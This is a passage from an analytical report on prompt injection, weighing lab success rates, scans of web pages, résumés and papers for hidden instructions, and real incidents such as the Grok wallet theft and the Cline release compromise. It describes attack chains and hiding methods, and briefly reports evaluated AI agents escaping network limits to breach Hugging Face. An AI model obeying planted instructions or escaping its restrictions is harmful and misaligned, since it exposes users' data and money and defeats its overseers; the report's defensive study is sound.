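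Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection in some settings. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attacker given 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Those percentages correspond to 11 and eight of 14 scenarios. In later tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in seven of 14 scenarios and against Opus 5 in one, though the scenarios and the attacker may have changed between tests.

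Progress in coding looks less steady. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test that VentureBeat described, but in the newer test the automated attacker broke Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios with extended thinking and 38 without it. The model may have got worse or the attacker better, and these figures don't show which. A model's resistance can also vary by setting. Extended thinking cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 17.4 to 7.0 percent in coding but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the browser.

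### When the reported rate is zero

In the browser test, no attack got past auto mode in any of the 129 scenarios. This result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 percent per scenario, because even at a rate of 2.3 percent there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.977^129 is about 0.05). This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

Anthropic expects auto mode to be strong because its two layers inspect different things and should fail independently. If each layer missed 5 percent of attacks, only 0.25 percent would get past both. But this calculation, like the formula for repeated attempts, requires independence, and a planted request that looks like ordinary business might get past both layers for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

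An attack success rate near zero can also mean that the application has stopped working. The most effective defence that Cui and colleagues tried on Llama3-8B encoded all outside text, so the model had to decode it before use. The success rate fell to 0.08 percent, largely because the model often failed to decode the text and gave meaningless answers. A success rate should therefore be read alongside a measure of how well the system still does its job.

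Deep and colleagues tested nine set-ups, including one with no defence. Only the two that filtered the model's output leaked nothing, over a total of 15,000 attacks. The filter blocks any response that contains strings from the system prompt, but the scoring program looked for the same strings. A reply that spelled out a secret with a space between the letters could have passed the filter and been counted as no leak. The experiment shows that software can reliably block an exact string whatever the model generates, but it doesn't rule out leaks in other forms.

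Their conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke also goes too far. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks counted as leaks, and the worst scored 0.1, too low to include even one secret. They report a leak rate of 0.5 percent, calculated as a share of attacks. Elsewhere in the study, the leak rate is the share of ten-message rounds with a leak, which could be as high as 4.6 percent in this test. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying defences, and the paper recommends those tools.

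### Reasons a real attacker might do worse

A laboratory test usually skips several obstacles that a real attacker must overcome. Anthropic selected its browser scenarios so that the model always saw the planted text. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the email first had to get past a detector, and then Copilot had to retrieve it. A laboratory rate is therefore the chance that the model follows a planted instruction once it has read it. A real attack's chance of success is that rate multiplied by the chance that the instruction reaches the model.

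Testers also give the attacker opportunities he would rarely have in practice. Anthropic points out that its automated attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection each time he tries. The stranger who writes to the support assistant cannot see its system prompt, and if staff review the drafts, he may learn only that no link arrived when an attack fails. Two hundred emails about the same customer's account would also attract attention.

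Success rates also depend on the model. Three of the four models that Cui and colleagues tested date from 2024, so the 62 percent figure may be too high for a company that uses a leading model from 2026. But many companies run small models to save money, and for them the older results may be closer to the truth than the figures for Opus 5.

### Reasons a real attacker might do better

Fixed attacks and short tests make a system look safer than it is, as the experiments with StruQ and the long campaigns against Gemini showed. Tests that their developers call adaptive can also overstate safety. In Anthropic's coding test, the automated attacker had practised on an earlier set of models before the company used it against Opus 5. An attacker that practised on Opus 5 itself might succeed in more than 13 of the 40 scenarios. If the earlier set included Opus 4.8, part of Opus 5's apparent improvement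 over that model comes from the attacker's training.

A test can also miss successful attacks if it covers too few tools or goals. The attack through the Mac's Terminal application would have counted as a failure in a test that checks only for a forbidden tool call, because the data left through the display program. So would an instruction that an assistant saves and acts on 100 sessions later, if the test ended with the first session.

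The attacker's last advantage, which averages conceal, is that he can choose his target. Testers give each scenario equal weight, but a criminal who finds one assistant that follows his instruction 7.5 percent of the time has no reason to use his remaining attempts on the 13 that never do. By the formula, he has a 54 percent chance of succeeding against that one assistant within ten emails.

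## Reading counts from the web and from company data

Outside the laboratory, an attacker must first put text where an AI system will read it. Several teams have searched web pages, résumés and scientific papers for planted instructions. Their counts are good evidence of whether such text is present, but weaker evidence of what its writers wanted. Few of the counts can establish whether any model followed the instructions. Readers can easily mistake a count of planted instructions for a count of successful attacks, so each figure below needs a note on which it measures and how much text the researchers searched.

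### How many web pages contain an instruction

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. This sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, including many variations on telling a model to disregard its instructions.

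The phrases turned up 27,860 times, but more than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After reviewing the matches, partly in groups, the researchers kept only text that worked as an instruction to an AI system. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts:

9,676 pages / 1.2 billion ≈ 8 per million

285 hosts / 24.8 million ≈ 11 per million

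Both rates are useful because a website's owner can add the same line to every page at once. Owners had placed 81 percent of the injections on their own sites. More than half of these were in HTTP headers, which a web server sends with a page and browsers do not display. Another 18 percent of all the injections were in material that a platform hosts for other people, such as job advertisements.

Only 220 injections, on 127 pages (about one page in nine million), were in users' comments or posts. These most closely resemble the GitHub attack, in which a stranger leaves an instruction on somebody else's page.

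To study the wording and purpose of injections, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet. They found these by searching directly for suspicious phrases, so the additions don't measure how common injections are. The figures below on templates and purposes cover the combined set of 15,387 injections.

Most of the injections are copies, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of them. The most common, an instruction to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another, a request for a story on a given subject, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The number of hosts may also overstate how many people are involved. One template appears on 1,018 hosts, and an unusual header, X-LLM, appears on 1,017. These two groups of hosts are probably almost the same, in which case a single operator or piece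 of software could account for about half the hosts in the combined set.

### What the writers wanted

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by purpose. An injection can have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil the AI's output or damage its system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
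| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or a system prompt | 13 | 10 |

The typical writer seems to be a website owner annoyed that AI companies copy his pages. He wants their programs to stop collecting the pages or to collect rubbish instead. Khodayari and colleagues class requests for rubbish as offensive and requests not to reuse material as defensive, but many owners made both at once. In one injection in their data, the writer asks for random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up all their intellectual property.

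The injections meant to expose AI visitors also have little to do with theft. For instance, some job advertisements include an instruction for any AI writing an application to begin by stating that it is a bot. If the AI complies, the company learns that the applicant used one, and the AI has followed an instruction the applicant never gave. This is an indirect injection by most definitions, though few people would consider it a crime.

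Requests that could do serious damage are rare. The set contains 13 attempts to obtain secrets or a system prompt, and 157 commands to do things like delete files or wipe a database. Together they make up about 1 percent of the set. Some of the attempts to obtain secrets are hard to take seriously, such as one that asks the model to email its prompt data along with a limerick about cheese. Even if all 13 came from the Common Crawl part of the data, they would appear on no more than one page in 120 million.

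Promotion falls in between, because the writer stands to gain and the reader may get bad advice. But a few sites account for a large share of the count. Of the 1,521 promotional injections, 542 are instructions to the AI to cite a page as an authority, and nearly all of those seem to come from one host. There are 48 attempts to promote a job candidate, on 23 hosts.

### How often models followed the instructions

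Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They drew 100 different injections at random, each with one of the pages that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise those pages. Each model received every page in four formats:

- plain text, with the page's HTML code removed
- the HTML code, including comments and hidden elements
- the server's whole response, including headers
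- a structured description of the page as a browser would display it

The researchers read the answers from all 5,200 runs and found that the model had followed the planted instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 3.9 percent for plain text, 1.1 percent each for the HTML code and the browser description, and 0.2 percent for the whole response.

| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer | Pointed out the injection |
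|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large (70 billion and above) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Commercial, size unpublished | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

The three small models had the highest rate, 8 percent (24 of 300 runs), when reading plain text. The other classes of model followed between 2.4 and 3.4 percent of the instructions in plain text. The two commercial models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a small model from ByteDance.

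Khodayari and colleagues attribute the effect of format to whether it preserves signs that text is hidden. HTML code shows that a paragraph has white letters on a white background, or that it is a comment no visitor would see. Plain text removes those signs, so the paragraph looks like the rest of the article. They also warn that the low rates for HTML and whole responses are partly due to long inputs that some models could not handle, since about a fifth and a quarter of those runs, respectively, ended in errors. However, leaving out the failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4 and 0.3 percent, still well below the rate for plain text, so the errors do not explain much of the difference.

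The plain-text rate could be too low. Text made from a page's HTML does not include HTTP headers, so if the sample contained instructions from headers, the models did not receive them as plain text.

In six runs, the model warned about the planted instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

These rates give a rough estimate for an AI system that reads random web pages as plain text. Out of a billion pages, about 8,000 would contain an injection, and at 3.9 percent the model would follow about 300 of them. That is a nuisance for a company whose software reads the whole web. One person's assistant, reading 100 random pages a day, would follow an injected instruction on average once in almost 90 years, and it would most likely be a request for random numbers.

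The estimate is only a guide to scale, since nobody reads pages at random and the trials gave rare wordings the same weight as common ones. It also does not account for harm, because Khodayari and colleagues do not report compliance by purpose, and it is unclear whether the 81 successes included any of the dangerous requests. The models had no tools in these trials, so they could not have deleted a file or sent out a secret. The researchers acknowledge that an agent with tools might do better or worse.

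Rates in some laboratory tests are much higher than 1.6 percent, partly because an adaptive attacker revises his text until it works on a particular model, whereas most of the website owners wrote or copied one line and left it there. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection then.

### Google's scan and the 32 percent rise

In April 2026 Google published the results of its search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. Its researchers first searched for well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

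Google describes much the same mixture as Khodayari and colleagues. It found pranks, such as a hidden request to change the assistant's tone, and attempts by businesses to get AI assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some authors only wanted the assistant to add useful context to its summary. Others tried to keep AI agents away, including one who directed them to a page that never finishes loading.

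In the malicious categories, Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands telling AI assistants to delete their users' files. It judged them unsophisticated, mostly the work of individual website authors running experiments or playing pranks. Researchers had published effective methods of data theft in 2025, but Google did not see attackers using them in significant numbers.

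The most widely quoted figure from this report is a 32 percent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number for either month, so a reader cannot judge the rise. Chance alone could easily produce an increase from 25 cases to 33, but an increase from 2,500 to 3,300 would be hard to dismiss if the cases were independent. Google also doesn't explain whether it counted pages, websites or individual passages. The story template on 1,463 pages of two hosts illustrates how one owner who edits a page layout can add hundreds of pages to a count in an afternoon.

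Khodayari and colleagues' data cannot fill this gap. They took the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and found that fewer of them had one in earlier months. The earlier totals are too low, and the apparent growth is unreliable, because their list would omit any page whose owner had removed an injection before October.

Google expects these attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work. The forecast is reasonable, but it rests mainly on this argument about attackers' incentives, since one rise over three months is weak evidence of a trend. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered Google's report the week it appeared, described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, but the rate is still only eight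 pages per million.

### Collections of cases from security companies

The same article also covered a report by Forcepoint, a company that sells web filtering. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live websites that Forcepoint found by watching for four phrases. He does not state how many sites Forcepoint examined, so we can't calculate a rate from the ten cases. He concludes that attackers are actively using the technique as a weapon and that in every case "a real-world action executes". But he does not identify any AI agent that followed the instructions on one of the pages.

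Some of the cases can also be read as less harmful than he suggests. He classifies one page as an attempt to steal an API key, a credential that lets software use a service. The page's hidden text also includes an instruction not to give away "the flag". In hacking competitions, the flag is the secret that contestants have to find, so the page may have been a puzzle whose author didn't want an AI to solve it. Another page contains an instruction to write a poem about corn, and a third contains instructions to recommend the site's author as a consultant and to keep mentioning cows.

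In another case, the instruction, written in tiny white text, is for the AI to send its user to a certain website and then stop. Sewani calls this technique one of the most widely deployed in the wild. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 such instructions, but all were on one host. Sewani also takes the fact that sites share wording as a sign of organised tooling. Copying would explain the shared wording equally well, and Khodayari and colleagues, who had far more examples, found no evidence of coordination.

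Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) is a longer collection. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks and lists four of its products near the top of the article. The team describes 22 techniques for hiding or disguising instructions. It rates the severity of each case by what the writer of the instructions was trying to achieve, because defenders have little information about which techniques succeed.

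Rating attacks by intended harm makes weak ones look dangerous. A hidden comment that tells any AI reading it to delete its database counts as "critical", the highest of four levels, although few AI systems that read web pages can delete a database. Google found similar commands and considered the one it described unlikely to succeed. The two companies hardly disagree about the facts, but Google was judging likely harm rather than intended harm.

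Unit 42 has the best evidence of real criminal intent. In December 2025 it reported a web page with a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses", including a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 versions of an instruction to approve the advertisement, apparently aimed at AI systems that check advertisements for fraud. The writer had hidden them in different ways, including invisible text, several languages and code that assembled the message only after the page had loaded. This much effort to sell a fraudulent product shows that the writer was serious. Unit 42 states that it knows of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in use.

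Another of its cases is a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint's list includes the same website, so adding the two collections would count it twice. Neither company reports that any payment took place.

Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither Google nor Unit 42 estimates how common injections are on the web. Collections of cases are still useful for learning which methods people try, but they are a poor guide to frequency. A security company has good reason to publish its most alarming finds and none to publish the pages where it found nothing.

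Unit 42's article also shows why injections are hard to count. It opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands quoted on it. A broad enough search for instructions to AI in web content would count this as an injection.

### Hidden text in résumés

Most website owners gain nothing if an AI obeys them, but a job applicant can gain a great deal if an automated résumé screener does. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the study.

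The detector looked for text that a computer can extract from the file but a person can't see because the letters are tiny, match the background or leave almost no mark on the page. A language model then classified the hidden text as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 percent. The rate was 1.19 percent among 83,277 recent applications and 0.91 percent among 113,405 résumés from July 2019 to December 2025.

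The headline figure is much smaller under the definition of prompt injection used here. In over 90 percent of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained no instruction, only skills, qualifications or phrases copied from the job advertisement, which the applicant hoped a keyword search would pick up. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, before language models were common in recruitment. The practice is deceptive, but it also works on software without a language model.

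Explicit instructions, such as a request to rate the candidate highly, appeared in 9.5 percent of flagged résumés in the recent group and 4.3 percent in the older one. That comes to about 140 résumés, or some 700 per million searched, which is almost 90 times the rate for web pages. The ratio is very rough because the two searches used different methods, but it makes sense that people plant more instructions where they expect a machine to read them and have something to gain.

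Zhang and colleagues call their 1 percent a conservative lower bound, but their own checks don't settle whether it is one. They compared the detector with a slower one on 62,029 résumés and inspected samples by hand. The results imply that about 110 of the 793 résumés flagged by the main detector were false alarms, while it missed 41 real cases that the slower detector caught. On this evidence, the true rate in that group was slightly lower than the reported one. However, they inspected only 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had passed, and found nothing hidden. A sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting 2 percent of résumés, which would more than double the total.

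The trend is also less clear than Zhang and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that prevalence has risen noticeably over the past one to two years. In the older group, the rate was between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. In the recent group, it fell from around 1.5 percent to 1.0 percent, though the estimated number of manipulated résumés still grew because hireEZ processed more résumés. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers learn about the trick, but they have no direct evidence.

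All the data come from one company, which has built both detectors into its own product. The study also doesn't show whether the hidden text worked, because the résumés had no record of who was hired and the researchers chose not to test the text on a live screening system. They suspect that keywords are popular because screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education before it compares candidates. A hidden skill can end up in the right field, while an instruction to hire the applicant may be discarded.

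### Hidden instructions to reviewers of scientific papers

Scientists whose papers are under review have a similar motive, because some reviewers give the manuscript to a language model. According to *Publish to Perish* (2025), people discovered in June 2025 that several papers on arXiv, an online archive for research papers, contained instructions to such models. One author had put the instruction in white text at the end of the paper.

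*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 papers of this kind. Ten demanded a positive review, and some of these also told the model not to mention weaknesses. Three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two made both demands. The other three gave the reviewer a detailed outline to follow. As on the web, several authors used identical wording, which they probably copied from a common source.

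Dividing eighteen papers by the more than two million on arXiv gives a tiny fraction, which would be the true rate only if somebody had searched them all. A better denominator for estimating the danger would be the number of papers that reviewers gave to a language model, but nobody outside the journals and conferences can count those.

The intent is clearer here than on most web pages, because the author wanted a favourable decision and hid the request from human readers. There is also some evidence that the method can work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions led AI reviewers to give higher ratings and report fewer weaknesses. It also cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. A search for hidden text would not detect that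 kind of influence, because it requires no planted instruction. None of these experiments shows that any of the 18 papers got a better review than it deserved.

### What these searches cannot find

A search for well-known phrases will mostly find attackers who use them. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 percent of the injections they found were attempts to replace the model's task outright, and they suggest that defenders concentrate on that pattern. But much of their search list consisted of ways to tell a model to disregard its instructions, so the search method largely determined the result. Google's finding of low sophistication has the same weakness. Its researchers acknowledge that they may have missed uncommon wording, which a sophisticated attacker would use. The résumé study avoided this problem by searching for hidden text regardless of its wording, but it would have missed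 instructions in visible text.

A phrase search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email even if it had been on a public web page, because the email never mentioned an AI. The search would probably also have missed the email to the support assistant, which contained a polite note from a supposed manager.

These searches would also have missed that email, because none of them covered private mail. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login and sites that block crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google has observed injections on social media and plans a separate study. The searches also left out shared company documents, private code and saved memories.

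Khodayari and colleagues list other gaps in their method. It could miss instructions in images or in languages other than English, and it would miss planted text that a website shows only to AI agents. They therefore call their count a lower bound on explicit, text-based injections on the public web, and they do not estimate how many others there may be.

Targeted attacks are also a problem, and better searching would not solve it. Someone who wants one company's customer accounts needs to send only a few emails to one address. Those emails would hardly affect a count of all the world's email, but they could do that company serious harm. Eight pages per million is a sensible starting point for software that browses the public web, but it gives almost no information about a mailbox that any stranger can write to.

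The company with the support assistant can find out more easily than any outside researcher, because it has the messages and knows how many it received. The reset tool's log also records where each link was sent. By comparing that log with its customer records, the company could find every link sent to an address not on file, whatever wording the attacker used.

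## Checking reported incidents for real losses

If the support company finds in its log that a reset link went to an address not on file, and the customer tells staff that she has lost her account, the company has a victim and an email it can test as the cause. Few published reports of prompt injection include both. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), for example, describes four attacks on AI agents within ten days. All four were the work of research teams and nobody was robbed, though they are evidence of what an attacker could do.

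### How to grade an incident report

Four questions separate a confirmed loss from a demonstration, an attempt or a different kind of break-in.

1. Hostile party: did someone other than a researcher or an invited tester attack a system in real use?
2. Cause: would the outcome have happened without the injected text? If a flaw could have let the attacker in, that doesn't prove he used it.
3. Loss: did anyone outside a test lose data, money or control? Control can mean an account, a computer or the ability to decide what goes out under one's own name.
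4. Confirmation: who vouches for the answers, and how could they know? A victim with logs who admits an embarrassing failure is a good witness. An attacker's boast is a poor one, and ten articles based on the same post are still one source.

When a reported incident doesn't count as a real loss from prompt injection, it helps to record why. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, had no known hostile party or victim, but it still showed that the method worked. If prompt injection didn't cause a loss, the loss may still be serious, but the company would need to fix something other than how it handles untrusted text.

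### Two cases with a real loss

The clearest case of a real loss is a theft in May 2026 from a cryptocurrency wallet tied to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet, which came from Bankr, a service whose software transfers cryptocurrency on instructions posted on X. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

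The attacker gave the wallet a membership token, which unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions. He then wrote a coded reply on X that got Grok to issue a transfer instruction. Bankr's software treated the instruction as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens, worth about $174,000 at the time. He moved them to a second wallet and sold them.

Grok was a confused deputy here, since its account could command the wallet and the attacker could not. Bankr's team attributes the transfer to prompt injection. The team had blocked replies from Grok to prevent prompt injection between models, but dropped the block when it rewrote the software. It has since added a stricter block.

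Bankr says about 80 percent of the money has come back, which leaves roughly $35,000 in dispute. A group from the DRB community says the attacker offered to return the 80 percent only after people had obtained his personal details. Bankr could see the instructions its software received, but it also had a reason to direct attention to Grok and away from the missing block. Anyone can check the transfer on the public ledger.

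The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also lists the theft as a realised harm in its monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), adds that the reply was in Morse code. But the monitor labels the entry's text as AI-generated, so it shouldn't count as a second independent source.

The February 2026 compromise of Cline, a programming agent, is nearly as strong. Two months earlier, its developers had set up Claude to sort the problem reports that people post on Cline's GitHub page. Any GitHub user could post one, and Claude could run commands while reading it. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, explains how an attacker could have got from there to the company's releases:

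1. He posts a report with an instruction in its title, and Claude runs his code on a temporary machine. That machine has no permission to publish anything.
2. The machine shares a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with the job that builds Cline's nightly release. His code fills the cache until GitHub discards the genuine files, then puts altered ones in their place.
3. The nightly job loads the altered files, which gives him access to the credentials for publishing new versions.

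The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But staff deleted the wrong access token for npm, the public registry that distributes the command-line version of Cline, and left the exposed token active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0.

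That version differed from the previous one only in an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI assistant. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and the firm StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft's security team noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

Cline lost control of a release, and its users got software they had not asked for. The company found no sign that the intruder took user data. The intruder could have published something much worse, so the case is better evidence of the access an attacker might gain than of the harm such attacks usually cause.

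The evidence does not prove that a prompt injection led to the token's theft. Rizwan explains how an injection could have exposed the token and what the intruder did with it, but not how the intruder got it. He credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly job, which makes the injection route likely. Outside confirmation covers only the stolen token and the altered release, which Google's open-source security team recorded in OSV (2026), a database of software vulnerabilities. The problem report that carried the instruction, or a log of Claude acting on it, would settle whether an injection was the cause.

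### Cases with another cause

In July 2025 an intruder planted a prompt in Amazon Q, a programming assistant that developers add to their code editor. The prompt told an AI agent to wipe data. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) notes that the extension had over 964,000 installations. There were no known victims, so that number doesn't measure the harm done. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, states that the planted material reached customers in version 1.84.0 but failed to run because of a syntax error.

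The intruder got in through an access token with more permissions than it needed, not through prompt injection. The token let him add a prompt injection to the extension's public code, and Amazon's release process included the change automatically. The case does not meet the criteria for cause or customer loss, although Amazon did lose control of a release. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that he wanted to warn users, so his motive is uncertain. He still counts as a hostile party because he acted without permission in a product that people were using.

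A case from June 2026 closely resembles the support assistant. Meta had connected an AI support chatbot to its account recovery process. Willison relayed a report that attackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking the chatbot to link those accounts to new email addresses. He had doubted the story until several sources verified it.

The victims lost control of their accounts, which is the loss the support company fears. But the attackers apparently didn't need to disguise anything or override the developer's instructions. They made an ordinary request, and the system granted it without checking that they owned the account. Willison thought the incident hardly qualified as prompt injection. It would under a broad definition, but it is better classified as a missing identity check, because even a perfect filter for planted instructions might have let every message through.

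The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did real damage, but it also shouldn't count as a loss from prompt injection because no source shows that injected text caused it. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that agents OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 escaped their network restrictions, then used exposed credentials and software flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 production machines and reached private repositories.

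The article summarises OWASP's review of incidents disclosed in the third quarter of 2026. The other two incidents it highlights are self-spreading malware in software packages and a malicious package that a Claude agent published during an evaluation. It does not attribute either to prompt injection. OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for these applications, so it would have had strong reason to feature a large loss from prompt injection that quarter.

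### An admitted injection without a known loss

In December 2026, the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud confirmed an injection that it had written. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer's routine queries through the company's command-line tool had begun to return a long block of English text. The text contained a request for the AI agent running the queries to send back the computer's login name, an email address, the agent's operating instructions and other details the queries did not require.

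The developer supplied none of the text. He confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and found that the text appeared only when a request was labeled as coming from the official tool. The company then said the text was a measure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would stop sending such measures as prompts.

The company that wrote the injected text admits it, which is the best confirmation in any of these cases. But there is no evidence that any agent sent the data, and the company has not said whether it received any. Whether a provider trying to detect abuse is a hostile party is also debatable, although it had no authority to instruct its customers' agents.

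| Case | Hostile party | Injected text was the cause | Loss outside a test | Best witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's wallet, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Money | Bankr |
| Cline, February 2026 | Yes | Probably | Control of a release and of users' software | Cline |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Yes | No | None for customers | AWS |
| Meta's support chatbot, June 2026 | Yes | Doubtful, since an ordinary request was enough | Control of accounts | Press reports |
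| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No, OpenAI's own agents | No evidence | Control of systems and private data | OWASP's review |
| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | Disputed | No known outcome to explain | None known | Alibaba Cloud |

Only the Grok theft passes every check, and the Cline incident passes all but proof of cause. Six selected cases can't show how many others exist. Still, the largest confirmed loss among them is under $200,000, which is small for an attack publicly known since 2022, and most of that money was recovered.

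### Why there are so few large losses

People who follow the subject explain the shortage in several ways, and the explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Cheaper attacks exist | Criminals know about injection but mostly use other methods, and turn to it first where a success pays directly |
| Agents were unreliable | Attempts are common but completed thefts are rare, and losses grow as agents get better at long tasks |
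| Deployment was limited | Losses start among early adopters and grow with the number of agents that hold real permissions |
| Logs do not show the cause | Confirmed cases come mainly from places where the evidence is public, and better logging raises the count without any more attacks |
| Victims do not report | Outsiders reveal most cases, while very large losses still come to light |

The evidence on criminals fits the first explanation best. In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint described tools for sale on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Its *Notes from Underground* lists generators for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant may read the hidden instructions before the recipient has responded.

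Price can hardly be what keeps criminals from using these tools, since the tokens taken from Grok's wallet would have paid for about 97 years of the cheapest subscription. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. The tools may also not work well yet. One tool put its instruction in a part of a PDF file that an AI agent might never process. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) pointed out in November that Proofpoint had not established that these attacks were widely used.

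Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) covers a study of 16 criminal forums by the security firm Bitsight. Between February and August 2026, mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP (the standard for connecting agents to tools) rose by 67 percent. That figure combines all three subjects, so mentions of injection alone may have risen more or less. Jailbreaking remained the most discussed AI topic.

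The same study shows criminals making money from AI without prompt injection. One seller offers a hacking tool that runs on stolen AI credentials, so the victims pay for its scans. A separate campaign used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware, and more than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers for agents. These trick developers into installing malware, an old method of theft that doesn't require manipulating a model.

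There is also evidence that criminals use injections to try to steal money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. These pages are attempts, and would count as losses only if an agent had sent money.

The claim that agents were too unreliable for thieves to exploit is harder to test. An agent that often fails at its owner's ten-step task will often fail at a thief's as well. The Grok and Claude cases fit this claim, since Grok only had to issue one instruction and Claude probably only had to run one command for the attacker's code to take over. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

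Better agents could increase losses, but models have also become harder to inject. In a public challenge that Willison described in June 2026, about 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded. If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.05 percent chance of success, there would have been only about a 5 percent chance that they all failed, so the true success rate for emails of this kind was probably lower.

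The assistant had explicit rules against revealing the secret or running commands from emails, but the support assistant cannot ban everything this way. Willison took the result as a sign that the developers' training works, but he still advised against any system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

Limited deployment was probably a good explanation in 2023, when few assistants could do much, but it is weaker now. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes an experiment in which researchers examined websites of large companies and defence contractors for files that guide AI agents. On 120 domains, the files pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and supplied packages that sent them a signal when installed. A Fortune 500 company's systems responded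 in less than an hour, followed by a few dozen more.

Agents inside real companies were therefore already installing outside software because a document referred to it. The test involved no attacker, and the faulty references were apparently old or mistaken rather than planted. Still, it suggests that a criminal would have found targets. Limited deployment may still matter for financial losses, because far fewer agents can make payments than can install packages.

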